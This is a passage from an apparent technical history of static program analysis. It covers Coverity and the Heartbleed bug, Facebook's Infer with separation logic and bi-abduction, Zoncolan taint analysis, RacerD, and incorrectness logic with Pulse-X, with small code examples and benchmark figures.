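The tool must then parse the code, meaning work out its grammatical structure. There is an official standard for C, but programmers write whatever their compiler accepts. One networking company's code had this line:

```c
void foo(int a, int a);
```

Standard C forbids two parameters with the same name, but the company's compiler allowed it. The line was in a header, a file of declarations that many other files include, so Coverity rejected all of those files. Makers of embedded devices use even stranger extensions, and some safety-critical projects keep compilers that are decades old because replacing them would require a new certification. Coverity's engineers bought some of these old compilers on eBay.

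Coverity licensed a respected commercial parser but still had to write code to translate each compiler's dialect into something the parser could read. For 18 common compilers, this took 13,334 lines of code, ranging from 160 to 1,848 per compiler. By early 2009, Coverity had also changed the parser itself in more than 406 places. A team of some of the company's best engineers worked exclusively on this.

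Gaps of this kind are dangerous because nobody notices them. People notice false alarms, but code the tool skips produces the same empty report as code without bugs. A fault in the early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

### Heartbleed

In spring 2014 two teams independently found a serious bug in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. The bug, soon known as Heartbleed, was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

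```c
n = 256 * p[0] + p[1];      /* the length that the sender states */
memcpy(reply, p + 2, n);    /* copy n bytes into the reply       */
```

The code never compares `n` with the actual length of the message. A sender could state a length of 65,535, send one byte, and receive that byte followed by 65,534 bytes of whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

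In *Heartbleed and Static Analysis*, the computer scientist John Regehr writes that Coverity's free service for open-source projects listed 151 defects in OpenSSL, but Heartbleed was not among them. Regehr guessed that the tool had failed to track the data because the program reached it through two pointers in a row. He also replaced OpenSSL's own memory-management functions with the standard ones and ran Coverity again. This produced 173 new alarms, but none of them was for Heartbleed.

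Coverity's founders had known the relevant rule for years. The talk by Engler and colleagues describes a checker that warns when a program takes a number from a network message or another untrusted source and uses it as an array index or copy length without checking it. The checker found 125 errors in Linux and raised 24 false alarms. One of the errors, in a telephone driver, was very similar to Heartbleed: the driver copied as many bytes as an incoming message specified.

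Coverity's tool did not identify `p` as pointing to data from outside. In Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, Coverity co-founder Andy Chou attributes this to the convoluted series of structures the data passed through between its arrival and the copy. Chou and a colleague had trouble following the route even by hand. Making the tool trace such routes everywhere risked large numbers of false alarms or an analysis too slow to use.

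They found a shortcut in the first line of the fragment. Numbers on a network arrive with their most significant byte first, while most PCs store the least significant byte first, so programs have to rearrange incoming numbers. Such byte swaps are otherwise fairly rare, so the new check treats a number rearranged this way as untrusted. It prints an alarm if the number reaches a sensitive place, such as the length in a `memcpy`, before the program has validated it. The analysis starts one line before the dangerous copy and doesn't have to trace how the data got there. Coverity (2014) released the check to customers on 25 April.

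Regehr, in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, calls the idea "simple, sensible, and obvious — in retrospect". But Chou designed the check with this bug in mind, so catching it is almost no evidence of how many other bugs the check will find. Judging that requires results on other code. Chou reported a handful of further alarms in OpenSSL, which he hoped were false, and planned to try the check on more than 60 million lines of code.

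In 2020 a developer of U-Boot, a program that starts up embedded devices, traced a false alarm to the new rule. *New Defects reported by Coverity Scan for Das U-Boot*, on the U-Boot mailing list, shows that the program had reserved a piece of memory itself and filled it using byte swaps, which led Coverity to conclude that the contents came from outside. A change by Andrews to BIND 9, a widely used internet name server, quotes the same reasoning from another false alarm, this one about a hash function (which scrambles data into a short code) working on the program's own records. The rule can also miss real cases, because a length that arrives as decimal text needs no byte swap.

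A rule written after a bug is discovered can still find the same mistake in other programs and stop it from coming back. But it extends the tool's coverage only to similar bugs, and the next serious bug may well be of a different kind.

Other methods did find Heartbleed. According to Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Google's security team found it on 21 March by reviewing the source code, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on 2 April with a tool that feeds programs malformed input. A sound analyser would probably have caught it too. Regehr explains that one such analyser, Frama-C, would give `n` the range from 0 to 65,535, fail to show that the message was long enough, and keep printing an alarm until somebody fixed the code. Users would first have to describe OpenSSL's memory functions to Frama-C and deal with all its other alarms, and he did not expect anyone to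 finish that in "a week or three".

### Coverity today

By the end of 2009 Coverity had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code between them. Synopsys (2014), which makes software for designing chips, agreed to buy the company for about $375 million in February 2014, a few weeks before Heartbleed. The following year Synopsys (2015) bought Codenomicon. In October 2024 the investment firms Clearlake and Francisco Partners took over Synopsys's software-security business, which is now called Black Duck and sells Coverity.

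In July 2026 Black Duck (2026) added support for the Rust programming language to Coverity, along with the tool's first features based on language models, including one that helps sort real alarms from false ones. The scans themselves remain deterministic, so the same code gives the same result each time.

The free service that checked OpenSSL still exists. According to Coverity Scan, more than 9,700 open-source projects and 54,000 developers use it. Projects with fewer than 100,000 lines can submit up to 28 versions a week, and those with more than a million lines can submit up to 7. Projects can use the service only if Coverity supports their build environment. Paul (2025), in *Coverity scan*, told fellow FreeBSD developers that the service no longer accepted code built on that operating system, and that Coverity's support staff had confirmed the change. Coverity had once checked FreeBSD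 itself.

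## Infer, Zoncolan and the analysis of one procedure at a time

Many bugs involve more than one procedure (or function). For example, one procedure may return a null pointer, and another in a different file may dereference it. Astrée finds such connections by analysing a procedure again at every call, but this can multiply the work. If a program has 21 procedures and each calls the next one twice, the analyser goes through the last one 2<sup>20</sup> times, or more than a million. An analyser that goes through each procedure once and then reuses a short description of it needs only 21 passes.

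Infer and Zoncolan, two analysers from Facebook (now Meta), rely on such descriptions, called procedure summaries. Infer initially looked for memory errors in mobile apps, while Zoncolan looks for security holes in the code behind Facebook's website.

### What a summary contains

Facebook gives an example that Infer found in the Android app of the search engine DuckDuckGo. In simplified form, the code was:

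```java
void feedItemSelected(String id) {
    Feed feed = db.selectFeedById(id);   /* null if no such feed exists */
    show(feed);                          /* calls feed.getUrl()         */
}
```

Infer's summary of `selectFeedById` has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. The precondition is that `db` points to a valid object. The postcondition is that the result either is null or points to a valid object. The summary of `show` has the precondition that `feed` points to a valid object.

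When Infer analyses `feedItemSelected`, it uses these summaries instead of analysing the two procedures again. It considers both cases for `feed`. In the null case, the precondition of `show` fails, so Infer prints an alarm. The summaries leave out which feed the app fetches and what it displays, because neither affects whether a pointer is null.

### Cost, parallel work and re-analysis

*Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2011) calls an analysis compositional if it computes the result for a whole program from the results for its parts. The analyser must therefore be able to process a part without information about the rest of the program.

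When the analyser handles one procedure at a time, the total analysis time is roughly the sum of the times for the individual procedures. If a program doubles in size but its procedures stay about as long and complicated, the analysis takes about twice as long. Recursive procedures may need a few extra passes, because each depends on a summary that is not finished yet. Summaries with many cases also take longer to use, because the analyser has to compare the cases with the situation at each call.

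Procedures that do not call each other can be analysed at the same time on different processors. *Non-Termination Proving* (2025) describes how Infer schedules the work. When the analysis of a procedure `f` reaches a call to `g`, Infer looks up the summary of `g` in a database. If the summary is there, the analysis of `f` continues. Otherwise, Infer analyses `g` first, which may in turn require the summary of a third procedure.

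The stored summaries also save work when the code changes, because Infer has to re-analyse only the changed procedures and those that depend on them. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues report in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015) that a full analysis of Facebook's Android and iPhone code could take over four hours. Facebook ran one every night and stored the summaries. When a programmer submitted a change during the day, Infer used these summaries to comment on the change within about ten minutes on average.

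Another benefit is that a compositional analysis can fail on one procedure and still produce precise results for others. If a whole-program analysis fails to track a complicated data structure, it may produce no useful results for any code that runs later.

The difficulty is finding the preconditions. The analyser processes a procedure before it has any information about what the callers will pass, so it has to infer what the procedure requires. Calcagno and colleagues recall that with their previous tool, people had to write the preconditions or an artificial main program by hand, which meant studying a program for days or weeks before starting the analysis. Precise analyses of linked data structures had handled programs of only about 10,000 lines.

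### Separation logic

The Airbus programs never request extra memory while running, but most software does. The memory that a program obtains in this way is called the heap, and the program reaches it through pointers. Pointers are hard to analyse because two of them may hold the same address:

```c
*x = 3;      /* store 3 in the cell that x points to */
*y = 4;      /* store 4 in the cell that y points to */
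```

After these lines, the cell at `x` contains 3 if the two pointers differ and 4 if they are equal. Ten pointers can coincide or differ in 115,975 ways, too many for an analyser to consider at every assignment.

Separation logic is a way of writing descriptions of the heap that avoids most of these cases. Its basic statement is the points-to assertion

x ↦ 3

which describes a heap with exactly one cell, at address x, containing 3. The empty heap is written emp. The separating conjunction A ∗ B, read "A and separately B", holds if the heap can be split into two parts with no cell in common, so that A describes one part and B the other.

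The assertion x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 4 therefore describes two different cells, so x and y are different addresses. The assertion x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 4 can never hold, because one cell cannot be in both parts. If the program stores 5 at y, the analyser changes y ↦ 4 to y ↦ 5 and leaves x ↦ 3 unchanged.

A specification has the form {P} C {Q}. It means that if the code C starts in a state that fits P, it commits no memory error, and if it finishes, the final state fits Q. For example, the specification for freeing a cell is

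{q ↦ b} free(q) {emp}

This describes a heap with a single cell, whereas a real program may have millions. The frame rule closes the gap. From {P} C {Q} it allows us to conclude

{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

for any R, as long as C does not assign to a variable that R mentions. The rule is valid because C can run without error when the cells in P are the only ones it may use. It therefore cannot touch the cells in R, and whatever R says about them is still true afterwards.

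This rule lets a procedure's summary mention only the cells that the procedure uses, called its footprint. Calcagno and colleagues found an example in the mail server Cyrus, where one procedure frees a list whose items each have their own list, and calls a second procedure to free each inner list. The second procedure's summary describes only one inner list and omits the outer list.

### Bi-abduction on a small procedure

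The frame rule works only if the analyser can determine what to put in R. It also needs a way to discover missing preconditions. Bi-abduction does both at once. Suppose that the analyser knows A at some point in the code and that the next operation needs B. The analyser looks for a missing part M and a leftover part F such that

A ∗ M ⊢ B ∗ F

where ⊢ means "entails". M goes into the precondition of the procedure, and F is the part of the heap that the operation does not touch. The name comes from abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis that would explain something. *Infer's Separation logic and bi-abduction* compares the method with what a person might do, namely notice that the next step would be safe "if only" some further fact held.

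This procedure reads one pointer and frees another:

```c
int take(int *p, int *q) {
    int v = *p;
    free(q);
    return v;
}
```

The analyser starts from emp, as if the heap were empty. Reading through `p` requires a cell at `p` with some content a, and freeing `q` requires a cell at `q` with some content b.

| Line | Known before (A) | Needed (B) | Missing (M) | Left over (F) | Known after |
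|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int v = *p;` | emp | p ↦ a | p ↦ a | emp | p ↦ a, and v = a |
| `free(q);` | p ↦ a | q ↦ b | q ↦ b | p ↦ a | p ↦ a, and v = a |

Joining the two missing parts gives the precondition, and the last cell of the table gives the postcondition:

{p ↦ a ∗ q ↦ b} take(p, q) {p ↦ a, and the result is a}

(C also permits freeing a null pointer, so a full summary would have a second case for that.)

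Suppose a caller has three cells, r ↦ 7 ∗ s ↦ 8 ∗ t ↦ 9, and calls `take(r, s)`. Nothing that `take` needs is missing, and t ↦ 9 is left over. The analyser computes the state after the call as r ↦ 7 ∗ t ↦ 9 and the result as 7.

If the analyser could always add whatever was missing, it would never find a bug. In their first paper on the method (2009), Calcagno and colleagues therefore let it add a cell only if the resulting precondition can hold. Suppose that `take` also read `*q` after freeing `q`. The analyser would need a cell q ↦ c, but the precondition already contains q ↦ b, and q ↦ b ∗ q ↦ c can never hold. It would therefore report a possible error, which in this case is a real one.

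The summary's precondition requires two separate cells, so it excludes the call `take(r, r)`, which is safe because the procedure reads the cell before freeing it. Calcagno and colleagues knew that a more general summary would also cover equal pointers. They left it out because considering every pair of pointers would create too many cases, and they found that the lost precision did little harm in their experiments.

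### Loops and lists

Loops need an extra step, as they do with intervals. This one frees a linked list, in which each item holds a pointer to the next:

```c
while (x != NULL) {
    t = x;
    x = x->next;
    free(t);
}
```

The first pass requires one cell, and each later pass requires another cell that the previous cell points to, so the precondition would grow forever. After two passes, the tool replaces the two cells with a list of unknown length. The third pass adds a cell at the end, which the tool merges into the list, so the description of the cells stops changing. Since the loop ends when `x` is null, the precondition becomes "`x` is the start of a list that ends in null".

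This step is a guess, because code that works on lists of two or three items might fail on longer ones. The tool then analyses the procedure again with a sound method, starting from the guessed precondition. If it cannot prove the procedure safe, it discards the guess.

The tool found no specification for a program that merges two sorted lists. The program can stop before reaching the end of one list, and the tool wrongly concluded that this list might end in any value instead of null. The second analysis rejected every precondition based on this conclusion, which left none to use.

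### A null pointer in OpenSSL

In 2014, Infer's developers sent the OpenSSL project 15 reports of null pointers and memory leaks, and one of the project's core developers fixed them. One report concerned these lines in the file `ca.c`:

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The second line crashes if `revtm` is null. The null value comes from a procedure several calls down, in another file:

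```c
/* in ASN1_TIME_adj */
ts = OPENSSL_gmtime(&t, &data);
if (ts == NULL)
    return NULL;      /* after recording an error */
```

Infer analyses procedures before their callers. `OPENSSL_gmtime` may return null, in which case `ASN1_TIME_adj` also returns null, so the summary of `ASN1_TIME_adj` includes a null result. The procedures between it and `X509_gmtime_adj` can pass this result on, so their summaries include it too. When Infer reaches `ca.c`, the summary of `X509_gmtime_adj` gives two cases for `revtm`, null and non-null. The next line needs a cell at the address `revtm`. In the null case, Infer cannot add this cell to the precondition because no cell has the null address, so it prints an alarm.

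Infer also stores in each summary how the program can reach each result, so it can show the programmer the whole route. Here the route has 61 steps through eight procedures in six files. The Clang Static Analyzer, another open-source tool, did not report the error when Infer's developers tried it on OpenSSL. As far as they knew, the analyzer could follow calls only within a single file.

The developers could not tell whether the crash can happen, even after several hours of study. Infer had not traced a run from the start of the program to the faulty line, and the conditions under which `X509_gmtime_adj` returns null are complicated. However, other parts of OpenSSL check the result of `OPENSSL_gmtime` for null, which suggests the missing check was at least worth adding.

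They used the same bug to measure how much time the stored summaries save. Translating all of OpenSSL, more than 300,000 lines in 700 files, into Infer's internal form took five minutes, and analysing it on one processor took another 22. After they added the missing check to `ca.c`, running both steps again took 41 seconds in total.

### Three million lines of Linux

Before Infer existed, Calcagno and colleagues tested bi-abduction on large programs with a research tool called Abductor. In 2009, Abductor found specifications for 58.4 percent of the 101,330 procedures in a version of Linux with 2.5 million lines. This took 1 hour 54 minutes on one processor core and 29 minutes on eight. The extra cores made little difference for the smaller mail program Sendmail, which took about three minutes either way.

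The 2011 paper gives results for 13 programs, including these:

| Program | Lines | Procedures | Share with a specification | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 3,032,000 | 143,768 | 60.0% | 2 h 40 min |
| GIMP (image editor) | 705,000 | 16,087 | 53.6% | 2 h 20 min |
| OpenSSL | 224,000 | 4,982 | 67.3% | 24 min |
| BIND (name server) | 167,000 | 4,384 | 39.7% | 20 min |
| Apache (web server) | 102,000 | 2,032 | 52.5% | 9 min |

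GIMP has less than a quarter as many lines as Linux but took almost as long to analyze. Analysis time therefore depends heavily on what the procedures do, and "near-linear" is only a rough description.

Abductor counted a procedure as a success if it found at least one satisfiable precondition under which the procedure commits no pointer error. Callers may not always meet that precondition, so the results do not prove 60 percent of Linux safe. In a Windows driver of about 10,000 lines, Abductor found specifications for all 121 procedures, but one specification ruled out many of the paths through the code. Calcagno and colleagues therefore did not claim to have verified the driver as thoroughly as an earlier whole-program analysis had.

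Abductor failed to find a usable specification for most of the other procedures in the large programs. Very few exceeded the limit of one second per procedure. A failure can indicate a bug, but it can also mean that the tool's vocabulary was too limited. In Cyrus, Abductor reported 84 possible memory leaks among the procedures without a specification. A quick inspection showed that 19 were clearly real, 26 were false, and 39 were hard to judge without knowing the code well.

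These results are much weaker than the proof for the A340, but Abductor ran on all 13 programs without anyone writing preconditions or designing new domains for them.

### Where Infer's guarantee is lost

According to Facebook, Infer grew out of a series of research tools, the last of which was Abductor. Its creators founded the company Monoidics in 2009 and joined Facebook with it in 2013. Facebook made Infer open source in 2015.

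By the soundness theorem for the method behind Infer, if the algorithm produces a specification {P} C {Q}, then no run of C that starts in a state satisfying P dereferences a null pointer or leaks memory. Calcagno and colleagues warned in 2015 that this does not mean "no bugs are missed".

The theorem is about a mathematical model of programs that leaves out threads that run at the same time and dynamic dispatch, where a program selects at run time which version of a method to call. Android and iPhone apps use both. Abductor also assumed that library procedures without source code have no side effects. If such a procedure freed a cell, the analysis would continue as if the cell still existed and could miss a later use of it.

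The specification's guarantee also applies only when the caller satisfies P. Infer checks P at the calls in the code it analyses, but in an Android app the operating system calls some procedures directly. If Infer infers that such a procedure needs a valid `db`, and no analysed code calls the procedure, the analysis does not show that `db` will be valid.

According to Facebook, Infer only "sometimes" reports difficulties in constructing a proof, so an empty report can include both procedures that it has proved safe and procedures about which it could establish little. Its developers wanted programmers to trust the tool, so they concentrated at first on null pointers and resource leaks, which caused many of the recorded crashes.

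Finally, the tool may have bugs of its own or fail to read the code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested two versions of Infer on C and C++ code spanning ten years. Version 1.1 failed to build 232 of the test cases, and version 1.3 failed on 108, usually because parts of a project stored elsewhere were missing, which has nothing to do with Infer's logic. Even a successful run may have left out the files that matter, so the study distinguishes between producing a report, reading some source files and reading the changed files.

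Infer and Astrée also have different strengths. In 2015, Infer handled the heap, which Astrée did not, but Infer was very weak on arithmetic. A summary that records which heap cells a procedure uses is little help in proving that a digital filter never overflows.

### Zoncolan and the flow of untrusted data

Summaries can be simpler still if the property concerns only where data goes. Taint analysis follows data from a source, such as a form that a user fills in, to a sink, an operation where malicious data could do harm. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) explains the method with a vulnerability that an outside researcher reported. Simplified, the code was:

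```php
function render() {
    $name = getRequest('username');        // comes from the user
    return confirmationForm($name);
}

function confirmationForm($name) {
    $url = "https://facebook.com/groups/add_member/" . $name;
    return form($url);                     // submits the form to $url
}
```

The dot in `confirmationForm` joins two pieces of text. In a web address, each `..` means "go up one level", so if an attacker supplies `../../users/delete_user/` as the name, the form goes to the page that deletes the user's account instead of adding a member to a group. Facebook's forms contain a secret token to show that a request comes from one of its own pages, but this form has a valid token, so the token does not stop the attack.

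Zoncolan analyses each procedure separately. In `confirmationForm`, the address of the form is a sink. Zoncolan works backwards from it through `$url` to the parameter `$name`, and records in the procedure's summary that this parameter can reach the address of a form. In `render`, the call to `getRequest` is a source, and its result goes to `confirmationForm`. Zoncolan combines this with the summary to form a complete route from source to sink, and prints an alarm with the route.

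The summary records only how parameters, results, sources and sinks are connected, not the content of the text or the purpose of the form. Like Astrée, Zoncolan uses abstract interpretation, but it tracks far less information than Astrée, which tracks the ranges of 10,000 variables.

This makes the analysis very fast. Facebook reported in 2019 that Zoncolan could analyse the website's entire code, more than 100 million lines in the Hack language, in less than 30 minutes without any stored results. That is at least 55,000 lines a second. The talk abstract *ECOOP's Static analysis for security at the Facebook scale* (2016) gave a time of 13 minutes for the codebase as it was then.

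People still have to define the sources and sinks. Facebook's security engineers began with hundreds of reports of past vulnerabilities and worked out which kinds static analysis could catch. When they find a new kind, they write a rule for it, inspect the first alarms and adjust the rule to remove false ones. Once the rule is precise enough, Zoncolan applies it to every code change, thousands of times a day. In the example above, the engineers could also tell programmers to build web addresses with Facebook's own tool, which prevents the attack.

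Facebook acknowledges that Zoncolan cannot find every issue. It raises no alarm about a dangerous data flow if nobody has listed the flow's source.

### Infer and its relatives in 2025 and 2026

Facebook has built similar tools for other languages. Facebook's *Pysa* describes an analyser for Python that uses the same algorithms as Zoncolan and shares some of its code. Facebook (2021) then released Mariana Trench, which checks mobile apps for security problems.

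Infer has become a platform that runs several analyses, including RacerD, which looks for data races. According to Infer's changelog, version 1.2 replaced bi-abduction as the default memory analysis with Pulse, which aims to report bugs that can really occur. The project's page *Infer's Biabduction* announced that the next release would remove the old analysis, and version 1.3 did so in 2026. Infer's release notes also list new support for Python and Swift, and experimental support for Rust.

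Infer kept using summaries after the change of engine. At a conference in January 2026, the keynote *VMCAI's Current State of the Industrial-Strength Infer Static Analysis Platform* still described Infer as compositional and based on separation logic and abstract interpretation. A talk the same day, *POPL's An LLVM frontend for Infer for Swift analysis*, explained why Meta wanted to analyse Swift, which it increasingly uses in its iPhone apps. The main targets are null-pointer crashes where Swift code interacts with the older language Objective-C, and retain cycles, in which objects keep each other in memory after the program has finished with them.

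Research on bi-abduction continues outside Infer. *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (2025) describes bi-abduction as unique among principles for analysing linked data structures because it lets a tool analyse program fragments compositionally.

Infer's developers have also moved on to programs that never finish. *Non-Termination Proving* presents an extension of Pulse that finds endless loops and endless recursion. Recursion is awkward for any analysis based on summaries:

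```c
int f(int n) { return g(n); }
int g(int n) { return f(n); }
```

To summarise `f`, Infer needs the summary of `g`, which depends on the summary of `f`. Infer keeps a list of the procedures it is currently analysing, so it detects that the call to `f` is recursive. The extension records this call and its argument. Here `f` receives the same `n` as before and nothing else has changed, so the program will repeat the same calls until it runs out of memory. Infer 1.3 includes a check for recursive calls of this kind.

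## Proving that a reported bug is real

Infer originally tried to prove that procedures were safe, but Facebook used it to find bugs. According to *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022), Infer's developers used rules of thumb, refined with programmers' feedback, to decide which failed proofs to report as bugs.

An analyser designed to find bugs can aim for the opposite guarantee, that every bug it reports is real. It may still miss bugs, so an empty report does not show that the code has none. On its own, this guarantee is as easy to achieve as soundness, since a tool that never reports anything satisfies it. It is harder to keep the guarantee and still find many bugs.

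### Incorrectness logic

In an ordinary specification {P} C {Q}, also called a triple, the postcondition Q covers every final state that C can reach from P, and perhaps some that it can't. In *Incorrectness logic* (2020), Peter O'Hearn, one of the inventors of bi-abduction, proposed a counterpart with square brackets:

[P] C [Q]

O'Hearn's triple [P] C [Q] means that every state in Q can be reached by running program C from some state in P. Q is an under-approximation, so it may leave out some reachable states. O'Hearn also labels each result as a normal ending (ok) or an error (er). If [P] C [er: Q] is true and Q contains at least one state, then C can fail when started from a state in P.

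Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, a lecture course, compare the two kinds of triple on a very small program:

```c
if (x % 2 == 0) y = 42;     /* if x is even, set y to 42 */
```

Suppose that `y` starts at 0 and `x` can be any whole number.

| Q | {y = 0} C {Q} | [y = 0] C [Q] |
|---|---|---|
| y is between 0 and 42 | true | false: no run ends with y = 30 |
| y = 42 | false: an odd x leaves y at 0 | false: no run ends with x = 1 and y = 42 |
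| y = 42 and x is even | false: an odd x leaves y at 0 | true |
| y = 42 and x = 6 | false: x may be 8 | true |
| y = 42 and x is even, or y = 0 and x is odd | true | true |

If the next line divides by 30 − y, an interval analysis raises a false alarm, because the range from 0 to 42 includes 30. Incorrectness logic does not allow that range as a result, so an analyser based on it cannot raise this alarm. If the next line divides by 42 − y instead, the third row of the table proves that the program can divide by zero.

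An under-approximate analyser may also ignore whole paths. Suppose it skips odd values of `x` to save time and infers that `y` is 42 and `x` is even. Every state that fits this description is reachable, so any error the analyser derives from it is real. An over-approximate analyser that skipped the same path would be unsound. If the next line divided by `y`, the analyser would infer that the divisor is always 42 and report no error, although every odd `x` causes a division by zero.

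According to O'Hearn, an analyser that proves a bug exists may skip some paths through the program but must keep the details along the paths it follows, such as which values within a range are possible, whereas one that proves correctness may discard such details but must cover every path.

Loops become easier for the same reason. Bruni and Gori use an example that amounts to this:

```c
x = 0;
while (more()) x = x + 1;
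if (x == 242) error();
```

An over-approximate analyser needs an invariant that covers every pass through the loop, whereas an under-approximate one can stop after five passes. It will then miss the error, but anything it does find is real. The logic also has a rule for reaching the error without following each pass. Since a state with x = n can always lead to one with x = n + 1, the value 242 is reachable.

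In practice, an analysis can ignore some paths and still miss few bugs. O'Hearn's slides for *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* give figures for Pulse, the analysis that later replaced bi-abduction in Infer, on a C++ codebase of hundreds of thousands of lines. With a limit of 20 alternative states at each point, Pulse found 97 percent of the issues it found with a limit of 50, and ran 2.75 times as fast.

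### RacerD

The idea of proving a theorem about a bug-finder came partly from RacerD, Infer's analysis for data races. In *RacerD*, Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) recall that the team set out in early 2016 to prove programs free of data races, and expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Late that year, Facebook's Android engineers asked for help. They were about to run the News Feed, the app's main list of posts, on several threads, and hundreds of existing classes had never had to run that way. The team gave up on proving the absence of races and built a tool that would quickly find many of them.

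The tool could not try every order in which threads might run. Two threads with 40 instructions each can interleave in about 10<sup>23</sup> ways, which would take more than 3.4 million years to check at a billion a second. RacerD instead summarises each method separately and then compares the summaries. In this Java class, the word `synchronized` makes a method hold the object's lock while it runs:

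```java
@ThreadSafe
class Store {
    int data;
    synchronized void put(int v) { data = v; }
    int get() { return data; }
}
```

The summary of `put` contains a write to `data` with the lock held, and that of `get` contains a read of `data` without it. RacerD reports a race when two accesses meet all of these conditions:

- they use the same expression, here `this.data`
- at least one of them is a write
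- at least one happens without a lock
- they can happen on different threads at the same time
- neither concerns an object that only one thread can reach

RacerD can miss races. It counts locks without telling them apart, so two methods that hold different locks look safe. It also doesn't compare different expressions that refer to the same object. The team tried two extra analyses to catch more races, but both caused too many false alarms to go into production.

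### The true-positives theorem

RacerD was neither sound nor free of false alarms, yet programmers found its reports accurate. In *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) looked for a mathematical explanation. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a modified version called RacerDX never reports a false race.

The most important assumption concerns conditions. Suppose that `Store` also has a field `frozen`, which never changes after the object's creation:

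```java
synchronized void put(int v) { if (!frozen) data = v; }
int get() { return frozen ? data : 0; }
```

No race is possible now, because `put` writes only to unfrozen stores and `get` reads only from frozen ones. RacerD ignores these conditions and still reports a race. The theorem applies to an idealised language in which either branch of a conditional may run, whatever the condition. In that language the race can happen, so the report is correct.

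Gorogiannis and colleagues call this an under-approximation of an over-approximation. Replacing conditions with coin tosses adds runs that the real program doesn't have, and RacerDX then reports only races that occur in this larger set. The assumption suits Facebook because most of its product code prevents races with simple locks rather than clever conditions. The idealised language also has only two threads, one lock and one class of objects, and it excludes recursion.

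The proof constructs a run that contains the race. Both threads start with the same object. The thread whose access needs no lock runs until just before that access and pauses. The other thread can then run until just before its own access, because the paused thread does not hold the lock. Both threads are now about to access the same memory cell.

This argument fails if an expression comes to refer to a different memory location while the method runs. After `b = new Box()`, for example, `b.f` is a field of a new object that the other thread cannot reach. RacerDX therefore drops a report about `b.f` if the method reads or assigns `b` itself.

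RacerDX's caution also makes it miss real races. Gorogiannis and colleagues ran both tools on six open-source Java projects. RacerDX made between 10 and 57 percent fewer reports than RacerD, excluding one project with only two reports. On avrora, a microcontroller simulator, RacerD made 143 reports and RacerDX made 92. The researchers then checked a sample of the reports that only RacerD had made. All of them were real races, so in that sample the change that made the theorem provable had removed no false alarms.

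The theorem does not hold for RacerD itself, which Facebook kept in production. It is meant mainly to guide people who design analysers, not to give programmers a guarantee. RacerD's developers used it this way when they decided, for example, that if only one thread can reach an object, RacerD should treat everything reachable through that object as safe too. This assumption can hide real races, but it removes false alarms and usually matches how people write code.

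### Manifest errors

An analyser that examines one procedure at a time has another problem, which this function illustrates:

```c
void set_ten(int *x) { *x = 10; }
```

The triple [x is null] set_ten(x) [er: x is null] is true, because the function crashes when it receives a null pointer. But the programmer who wrote it probably expects callers to pass a valid pointer, as is common in C. A tool that reported every true error triple would overwhelm programmers with such cases.

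Le and colleagues distinguish manifest errors from latent ones. An error is manifest if, from every possible starting state, some run of the procedure reaches it. All other errors are latent. An incorrectness triple alone does not prove that an error is manifest, because it guarantees only that each error state can be reached from some starting state. If a function crashes only when `x` is 7, the triple [any x] C [er: x = 7] is true, but callers that pass 8 are safe.

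The research tool Pulse-X combines incorrectness logic with the separation logic and bi-abduction that Infer already used. It recognises a manifest error from the procedure's summary alone. The summary must require nothing of the caller, and the error must not depend on a value the caller supplies or on the address of newly allocated memory. Pulse-X keeps latent errors in its summaries, so if another function always calls `set_ten` with null, the error becomes manifest there and Pulse-X reports it.

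Le and colleagues prove that if a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, then either no run reaches the procedure or some run of the program ends in an error. Pulse-X can therefore report the error without analyzing the rest of the program.

One such error was in OpenSSL:

```c
SSL_EXCERT *exc = app_malloc(sizeof(*exc), "prepend cert");
memset(exc, 0, sizeof(*exc));     /* fill the new memory with zeros */
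```

Pulse-X found that `app_malloc` returns either new memory or null. If it returns null, `memset` crashes regardless of what the caller has done. An OpenSSL maintainer rejected the report at first because `app_malloc` stops the program when no memory is available. But OpenSSL contained two functions with that name, and the path Pulse-X printed led to the other one, in the test code, which returned null instead. The maintainer accepted the report and changed that function to stop the program too.

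### Pulse-X and Infer on OpenSSL

Le and colleagues ran both tools on OpenSSL 1.0.1h, an old version, and checked which of the reported problems its developers had fixed since:

| Tool | Reports | Fixed since | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-X | 26 | 19 | 73% |
| Infer | 80 | 39 | 49% |

Pulse-X had the higher share, but Infer found about twice as many bugs that somebody later fixed. Both tools reported only eight of these fixed bugs. Pulse-X also reported only 4 of the 15 bugs that OpenSSL had fixed after the Infer developers' earlier reports. It had found five of the others but classified them as latent. One of these five was manifest in the main program, but only after 20 conditions and two loops, and Pulse-X reached its limit on the number of paths before getting there.

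Pulse-X made 30 reports on a 2021 version of OpenSSL. Le and colleagues judged 15 of them to be real bugs, 5 to be doubtful and 10 to be probably false. They sent the 15 to the maintainers, who accepted them all. One was a memory leak almost three years old. A maintainer suggested a different fix, but running Pulse-X on the suggested code showed that the leak was still there.

Pulse-X has a true-positives theorem, but 10 of its 30 reports were probably false alarms. The theorem does not cover library functions whose source is unavailable, and all the false alarms came from such functions. Pulse-X assumes that these functions can return anything. Suppressing every report that involved unknown code would have removed the false alarms, but it would also have hidden 5 of the 15 real bugs. Le and colleagues left engineers to decide whether to suppress such reports.

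Meta has built a slightly looser version of the manifest-error test into Pulse. According to Le and colleagues, this reduced false alarms enough for Meta to switch on null-pointer checks for codebases with millions of lines.

### Extensions of the logic

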